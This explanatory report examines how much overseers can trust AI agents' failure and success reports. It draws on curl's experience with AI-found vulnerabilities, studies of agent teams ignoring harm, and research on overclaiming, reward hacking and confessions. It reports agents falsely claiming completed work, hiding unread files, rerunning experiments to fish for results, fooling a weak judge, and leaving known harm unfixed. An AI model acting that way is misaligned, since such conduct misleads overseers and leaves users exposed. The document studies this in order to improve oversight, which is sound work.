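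According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, the team tried to filter out the worst reports by adding a form that asked people whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. Banning people did not help much either, because they could open new accounts the next day. A manager can remember which auditors raised false alarms, but a track record is of little use if the person reporting can discard it. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

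By then, the team had good reason to ignore anything written with AI, but it had not done so. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg described the first report that seemed to have used AI to find a real security problem in curl. In September 2025, another researcher, Joshua Rogers, correctly identified a problem in a feature that turned out to be broken for other reasons, and the team removed the feature.

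The team also went through 809 possible problems that two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, found. It confirmed and fixed about 15%, or roughly 120, as Stenberg (2025) told a mailing list in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. That rate is no better than the bounty's in its good years. But these findings came through people who worked with the team on them, so the team could judge the sender as well as the text.

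### When the reports became accurate

In spring 2026, the worthless reports almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%. Almost every report now used AI, and most were very good. Asked on social media what curl had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

That is not quite true, since curl had stopped paying for reports two months earlier, which may have driven away people who sent worthless ones for money. But in an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend. Those projects presumably did not all end a bounty that winter, so better AI tools probably explain most of the trend.

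| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Fewer than in 2025 | More than 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day | 15–16% |
| November 2026, one batch from Anthropic | 45 at once | 11% |

Better reports made the team's work harder. If each report still took between 1.5 and 12 hours, two a week would take 3 to 24 hours and seven would take 10.5 to 84. Genuine reports also take longer, because someone has to write a patch and a public description of the flaw. In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

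Stenberg (2026) explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that 22 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release in early October, and that one was serious enough for the team to bring the release forward. The team had already tried refusing all vulnerability reports throughout July. When somebody sent one to Stenberg's private address anyway, he ignored it.

Stenberg ignored that email because he was tired, not because he had weighed the warning and rejected it, so the case only resembles the deaf effect. He and his colleagues had announced in advance that they were too tired to read any warnings, though they stayed in contact with paying customers. He later called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no emergency that followed, but acknowledged that it was too early to be sure attackers had gained nothing.

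Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report its less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help. This gives attackers slightly more time to use them, but Stenberg accepted the risk because the maintainers could not keep up. His *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the first large batch handled this way. It contained 45 suspected vulnerabilities, sent on 5 November by a free service that uses Anthropic's AI to scan important open-source software.

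The maintainers agreed that five of the 45 reports described vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 described ordinary bugs, three described things that were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 reports (91%) described a real problem, but only five (11%) described the kind of problem they claimed to.

In Cuellar's terms, these reports were credible but had little perceived relevance. Many AI-found flaws in curl depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. A manager who stopped an auditor's reports because they were trivial would not be showing the deaf effect, unless one of them contained a serious warning.

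Some people have urged Stenberg to reject AI-written reports on principle. He replied that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI had found them would leave curl's users exposed. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

### Disbelief or too little time?

Stenberg has explained his decisions at length, but most maintainers have not. Anthropic's figures give a wider view. Its Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, lets selected organisations use its model Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source software itself and publishes a running count. These were the totals on 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026):

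| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched only 12% of the reported flaws. In May, according to figures posted to Openwall's security mailing list (2026), they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

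The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had patches and thought there was "something fishy about the data". If maintainers shared his doubts about Anthropic, they might have ignored the reports.

Maintainers' replies suggest that most of the unpatched reports had been read. Of the 5,087 reports, 4,458 remained unpatched, and maintainers had not replied to 1,452. Even if all 1,452 were unpatched, maintainers had replied to the other 3,006 unpatched reports, or 67%, so those were not left unpatched because nobody had read them.

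However, a reply does not prove that the maintainer believed the report, because Anthropic counts any response, including one that disputes the finding. It also counts a flaw as valid when the outside firm considers it real but the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. VulnCheck, a security company that has criticised the programme, noted that Claude and the maintainers often disagree about how serious a flaw is. A maintainer with too little time will naturally leave the flaws that seem least serious, so low relevance and lack of capacity can have the same result, an unpatched flaw.

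There is also direct evidence of overload. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. If they had thought the reports were worthless, they would more likely have asked it to stop. Companies' security teams and open-source developers have told VulnCheck that the volume of reports is overwhelming them.

Anthropic has the same problem. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible vulnerabilities, and human review is the slowest part of the process. Many warnings were therefore still waiting for review and had not reached a maintainer. The mum effect also keeps warnings from the people who need them, but in this case nobody was reluctant to speak.

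Adding staff would help separate the explanations. If a project hired two more maintainers and soon patched most of its backlog, it had lacked capacity. If the new maintainers also didn't act on the reports, the project probably doubted them or thought they did not matter. Until someone tries this, overload is the better-supported explanation. Overseers in an organisation that runs hundreds of AI agents could be overloaded in the same way, believing every failure report but not acting on most of them.

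### How teams of AI agents handle problems

The overseer may also be an AI agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 tasks and found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent using the same model. A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), used five of Anthropic's Claude models to investigate why.

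In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so a program that caught 27 of them and treated nobody else would cost:

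(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

No program could therefore meet both goals. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and catch at most half the cases. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers compared teams' choices with those of a single agent.

Each team had a project manager and eight coding agents. The manager divided the work into eight parts for the agents, who could not message each other in the basic version. Teams caught far fewer cases than single agents did with the three models that had the largest gaps, which were 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. The gap was only about 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

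More capable models did not always make worse teams. A second task was to write a program that recommended news articles, balancing views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Results from a single agent, or from a team on one task, can't be used to predict how a team will behave on another task.

To see what went wrong, the researchers had a Claude model read the transcripts of each run. It recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents that noticed the harm passed responsibility to someone else, argued that it did not need fixing, or did nothing. Teams using Mythos Preview tested the program and noticed harm less often than single agents, and were less likely to fix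 the harm they noticed.

Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. The agents mostly kept to their assigned part of the work. Users often want this, but it meant that no agent took responsibility for the safety of the whole program.

Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than the basic teams. The gap fell to 18 points when the researchers accounted for testing, to 17 when they added noticing harm, and to 4 when they added attempts to fix it. Together, these behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. Because the largest drop came with attempts to fix harm, the gap looks more like the result of teams ignoring known problems than failing to find them. But an agent can only try to fix harm it has noticed, so the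 steps are not fully separate.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so the behaviours may not have caused the gap. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its findings with quotations. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

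### What helped the teams

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. These are the average improvements over the basic team, in percentage points:

| Change to the team | Sepsis cases caught | Misinformation avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Document setting out the safety requirements | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coding agent as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
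| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Naming a safety lead worked as well as using a single agent on the sepsis task, but made almost no difference on the news task. Combining the lead with a safety document was the most reliable approach on both tasks. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own part of the work, but it did not make them test more or notice more harm.

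The group chat helped some models but not others on the sepsis task. Reviews by specially appointed agents, other coders or the manager did not reliably help on either task. Even telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole program did not reliably bring teams back to the level of a single agent.

In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethics scores above those of a single agent. Most of the other models had smaller gaps to close. Another Claude model scored the proposals. The study used only Claude models, so it doesn't show whether teams built on other companies' models behave the same way.

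### Is a safety lead like an auditor with an official role?

The safety lead seems to fit the human research on role prescription, because safety was officially its job. But it could also change any file in the project, so it did not have to persuade the manager of anything. An auditor with the same access could fix the software personally, even if the manager ignored the report.

In another version of the team, the researchers told all eight coding agents that they must report any safety concern to the project manager, which would decide what to do. This official duty made the agents more like ordinary auditors, but it did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Making every agent personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close it either.

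The published results do not show whether the manager agents ignored warnings or never received any. They may have received few, because agents in the basic teams noticed harm in only about 27% of sepsis runs, and an agent that never tests the whole program has nothing to report.

Giving one agent the power to act also has drawbacks. In these tasks, greater safety always meant more expensive treatment or fewer views, and a lead that responds to a false alarm can damage sound work. A company might accept these drawbacks for a medical program but not for every routine task.

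Researchers could measure the deaf effect in an AI manager more directly by planting a true failure report among the messages it receives and recording what it does. They could vary whether the report comes from the agent responsible for safety or from an ordinary coding agent, and could also plant false reports. Unlike the managers in the Dutch interviews, the AI manager would leave a complete transcript, and researchers could rerun the same project without the report.

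## How much weight should an overseer give an AI agent's report that it has failed?

An overseer should usually believe an AI agent's failure report and treat the task as unfinished until a check shows otherwise. In the few studies that allow a count, most failure reports were right. Success reports are less reliable, and in some recent tests agents claimed or implied success on most of the tasks they had failed. But an accurate failure report doesn't mean the task is impossible, because some agents give up on work they could finish.

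### Why failure reports and success reports need separate records

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 200 of them (all numbers here are invented). It reports 120 of the failures and wrongly reports failure on 16 of the 800 tasks it completed correctly.

| | Task failed | Task sound | Share of these reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports failure | 120 | 16 | 88% |
| Agent reports success | 80 | 784 | 91% |

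Both kinds of report are right about nine times in ten, but the agent hides 80 of its 200 failures, or 40%. The 91% figure is high mainly because most of the tasks succeeded. An agent that always reported success would be right 80% of the time but would give the overseer no information.

A single accuracy score can hide which kind of mistake an agent makes. The agent's reports are right on 904 of the 1,000 tasks, or 90.4%. A second agent could get the same score by admitting 184 of the 200 failures and wrongly reporting failure on 80 tasks it had done correctly. About 30% of its failure reports would be wrong, compared with about 2% of its success reports. The overseer should check the second agent's failure reports before having the work redone, and the first agent's success reports before relying on them.

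At least one real agent resembles the first of these. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave 361 tasks to agents that operate a desktop computer. The weaker agent solved about 116 and claimed success on 96 of those, so at most 20 of its 142 failure reports were wrong and at least 86% were right. But it also claimed success on 118 (48%) of the roughly 245 tasks it failed.

### How accurate have agents' reports been?

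The best results come from mathematics. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models 341 problems to prove in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The agents could run the checker as they worked. Of their 2,969 recorded final reports, 2,959 matched the official verdict. The other ten falsely claimed success, so every failure report was correct.

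Agents were much less accurate about how thoroughly they had read a set of files. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to do reviews such as a security audit and to explain what they had covered. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of runs. In most of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

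*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the closing messages of AI customer service agents with the company's database records. An agent might tell a customer that a refund was on its way when the database had no record of one.

| Work | Failed or incomplete runs | Share in which the agent claimed or implied success |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proofs | 1,369 | Under 1% |
| Desktop tasks, stronger agent | 71 | 90% |
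| Desktop tasks, weaker agent | About 245 | 48% |
| File reviews | 774 | 80% |
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |

The rows measure somewhat different things. For example, a file review can be incomplete and still find every problem. But agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

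The type of work seems to matter at least as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported correctly on 340 of its 341 Lean problems, but 56 of its 59 incomplete file reviews were misleading. The Lean checker gives a clear result, while an agent reviewing files has to keep track of what it has read. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could independently check whether the agent's work had succeeded, which may explain the low rate of false claims there. But only the telecom tasks had this arrangement, so something else about those tasks could be the reason.

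An agent can also be wrong without any sign that it knows better. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on deliberately altered websites. When one agent tried to return a purchase, the site sent back a forged success message, and the agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Training an agent to be more honest would not necessarily prevent this, because the agent may have believed the message.

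Research write-ups can mislead without containing a plainly false statement. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better method for training AI models. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments, so that random variation could make a useless method look better. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. The honest report was that the method did not work, or barely worked. The test covered one task and two main agents, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

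Similar problems occur in ordinary use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user reports, or 10.3% of those it studied, as complaints that an agent had misstated its own actions. Users rarely post about an agent's accurate reports, so these complaints can't show how often agents misreport their actions.

Developers now track this behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. An overseer should therefore treat a good score as a starting point and measure the agent on their own tasks.

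### When does an admission deserve extra belief?

People tend to believe a statement more when it harms the person making it. The closest thing an AI agent has to an interest is whatever its training rewarded. If training mainly rewarded finished tasks, the agent is unlikely to report failure without good reason, so its failure reports deserve extra weight, as do the optimistic project manager's rare warnings. In the invented example, the agent reports failure on 60% of failed tasks and 2% of sound ones, so a failure report is 30 times as likely when the task has failed as when it is sound.

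This reasoning does not apply to an agent that gives up easily. Early in their experiments, Arnal and colleagues noticed agents reporting problems as unsolved after spending only a small part of their $200 budget. They began to reject these early reports and make the agents continue:

| Model | Early failure reports rejected | Problems then solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 199 | 41 |
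| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 198 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 134 | 0 |
| Four other models | 203 | 9 |

The agents' early reports that they had not solved the problems were true. But an overseer who took "unsolved" to mean "too hard" would have been wrong about GPT-6 Astra 12 times out of 13 and, as far as the experiment could show, right about Claude Opus 4.8 every time. A failure report should therefore state how much the agent tried as well as what went wrong.

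A warning that an agent adds to almost every task deserves no extra weight either. Suppose another agent adds "I could not fully verify this" to 190 of its 200 failed tasks and 760 of its 800 sound ones. It has warned about 95% of its failures, but only 20% of the tasks with the warning (190 of 950) failed, which is the same as the failure rate across all its tasks. The overseer could make such warnings more useful by requiring the agent to name the test it could not run.

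The third exception is an agent whose developer has rewarded it for admitting problems. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After giving its main answer, the model receives a separate request for a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed and says whether it followed them. In training, a second AI model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

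The model loses nothing by confessing, so a confession is not a statement against its interest. It may still be reliable, because a false confession should also score badly. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the system to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and keep the reward for the original task. They argue that a confession is easy to verify because it points to a specific problem. If a model confesses that it wrote a program only to pass the tests, the scorer can check the relevant lines. A denial is much harder to verify, since the scorer must rule out every possible problem.

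One of OpenAI's experiments supports this argument. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and a weak AI judge scored the results. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

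OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model had an average 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and not confessing. As worded, this is a share of all answers, not of violations, so the share of violations the model did not confess to depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

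When the model failed to confess, it was usually confused or had not noticed its mistake, so confessions would probably not have helped with the forged message about the returned purchase. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess honestly when asked about a problem but not disclose problems nobody thought to ask about.

### How training can teach agents to stop reporting failure

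Many AI agents learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a set of tests, another AI model or a person.

Suppose that a grader gives 1 point for work it accepts as complete and 0 for anything else, including an honest failure report. The agent has failed the task, but a false claim of success has a 30% chance of getting past the grader. The average rewards are:

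honest failure report: 0

false claim of success: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Training would then favour false claims, even though the grader only ignored honest reports of failure and never punished them. A stricter grader would weaken this incentive but not reverse it, because a false claim with even a 5% chance of getting past the grader earns more on average than an honest report that earns nothing.

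The grader could instead give 0.4 points for an honest failure report, which would make honesty pay better than a false claim. But this could also encourage agents to give up. Suppose that an attempt has a 30% chance of success and that training deducts 0.2 points for the time it takes:

give up at once: 0.4

try, and admit failure if necessary: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.38

Deducting a point for each false claim the grader catches avoids this problem. A false claim is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so an honest failure report at 0 is better. Trying is worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so giving up at once is no longer the better choice. However, an honest failure report beats a false claim only if the grader catches more than half of the false claims.

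Graders that read an agent's account of its work may be unreliable. Advani tested five AI models as judges of customer-service conversations. The models rated conversations as more complete when the agent confidently said it had finished, whether or not it had. Graders with this weakness would reward agents for claiming success even when they had failed.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, provide evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes the grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

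The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. If an agent like this learned that graders don't reward failure reports, it would probably report fewer failures.

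That last step is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues did not test failure reports. The model versions they tested also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. Their experiment changed what the models believed about the grader, whereas real training changes behaviour through the scores. But OpenAI acknowledges that some training data already rewards a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty.

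An overseer who ignores an agent's failure report affects how the agent's next version behaves only if a developer trains that version on the overseer's ratings or on records of which tasks the overseer accepted. The next version could then report fewer failures, much as distrusted teams on the US state projects disclosed less to their auditors, although the agent would learn this from its scores rather than choose it as the teams did.

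### What should an overseer do?

Researchers have tested only part of one of these four steps with AI agents:

| Step | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| Give the agent a defined role in reporting failure | Inferred |
| Let each failure report trigger a check | Partly tested |
| Keep separate records for each model version | Inferred |
| Log a reason for every override | Inferred |

Giving an agent a defined reporting role means telling it that reporting failure is part of its job, and what counts as failed, incomplete or unchecked. The stronger desktop agent shows how instructions can discourage failure reports. Its prompt told it to report failure only for errors it could not recover from, and not to second-guess an earlier stage that had judged whether the task was possible. It never reported failure in about 9,100 calls to the model. The earlier stage had wrongly judged seven impossible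 tasks possible. In four of these, the agent correctly reasoned that the task was impossible but deferred to the earlier stage. Kumar and colleagues did not test a different prompt, so nobody knows how much one would have helped.

The role should include a duty to supply evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation to link status reports to records of the commands an agent ran, the changes it made and the resulting state of the system. But an official duty may not be enough. In the sepsis experiment, telling every agent to report safety concerns did not close the gap between teams and single agents.

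After a failure report, the overseer has to find out whether the task really failed and whether it can still succeed. The overseer could first look at the evidence, then send the task back once with more time, and finally pass it to a stronger model or a person. Arnal and colleagues tested sending tasks back. Across all nine models, they sent back 835 early failure reports, and the agents went on to solve 118 of the problems, or 14%. Sending a task back repeatedly might be counterproductive, since the agent could falsely claim success to end the process.

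The overseer should keep separate records for each model version, because versions from the same company can behave differently, and for each type of work, given GPT-5.6 Sol's contrasting results on proofs and file reviews. As with auditors, the overseer should score a report by the state of the task when the agent submitted the report.

Failure reports alone can't show how many failures an agent hides, so the overseer also needs to check a random sample of success reports. In the 1,000-task example, a sample of 100 success reports would turn up about nine hidden failures, which suggests about 80 among all 864 success reports. A new version of the agent will have only a short track record at first. If 88% of its failure reports are right in the long run, the share that are right among its first 20 could easily be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

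Finally, an overseer who overrides a failure report should record the reason, the evidence and what happened afterwards. The Phoenix executives launched the pay system without considering Gartner's findings, and this rule would at least have shown that they had no reason for doing so. If most of the overridden reports later prove right, the overseer is making the mistakes. Developers should also keep overridden reports out of training data until somebody has checked them. Otherwise, an overseer's error could teach the next version of the agent that an accurate failure report was wrong.

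### Does checking every failure report cost too much?

In the 1,000-task example, the agent reports 136 failures, so an overseer who checks every report checks fewer than one task in seven. Most of this work is hard to avoid, because somebody has to decide what to do about the 120 tasks that really failed. The extra work is checking the 16 false alarms, which keeps the company from redoing sound work.

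A company running many agents could be overwhelmed even by accurate reports, as curl's maintainers were. Automatic checks can handle some of them. Lean can check a proof, and a program can confirm whether a file exists or a refund is in a database. For work that is harder to check, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested a cautious automatic checker on claims in papers written by AI research agents. The checker certified 23% of the claims, and more than 90% of those certifications were correct. People would still have to review the other 77%, most of which were also traceable to a real result.

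If nobody has time to check a failure report, the task should stay marked as unfinished. This is also an inference, but keeping that label takes little effort and prevents people from mistaking a reported failure for a success when there aren't enough staff to check it.

Success reports take more work to check, since there are 864 of them and only about one in 11 is wrong. The overseer can check them selectively, starting with tasks where a hidden failure would do the most damage. Kumar and colleagues also built software that detects signs of trouble during a run, such as an agent often writing that something is not working, or no longer reaching any new screens. At one setting, it flagged 42% of failed runs and 7% of successful ones.

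If the alarm worked equally well in the invented example, it would flag about 34 of the 80 hidden failures and 51 of the 784 sound tasks. An overseer who checked these 85 tasks would find about 34 failures, compared with about eight in a random sample of the same size. The overseer would have to recalibrate the alarm for different work, and it would still miss more than half of the hidden failures.

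Acting on the alarm can also turn successes into failures. In a test at a more sensitive setting, a stronger model stepped in when the alarm went off and rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks. But the alarm had also flagged 46 tasks that the original agent had completed, and eight of these failed when the researchers reran them with the stronger model available, leaving a net gain of 15 tasks. The stronger model had not intervened in two of the eight, so chance explains some of the losses.

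In Advani's tests, AI judges did poorly at telling false claims of success from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task requirements. A simple program that looked at which words appeared in the conversation scored 0.83 on new tasks and ran about 3,300 times faster. The program would be more useful for choosing which conversations a person should check than for deciding whether the agent had succeeded.

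Checking takes the most effort for open-ended work, such as the research in Epoch AI's test, where researchers had to examine every result themselves. An organisation can reduce this effort by changing how agents write their reports. *Beyond fabrication* recommends inserting numbers directly from the files that record an experiment's results, instead of letting the agent retype them. A reviewer could then see which experiment produced each number, but would still have to judge whether the experiment was sound and whether the agent had left out others that failed.
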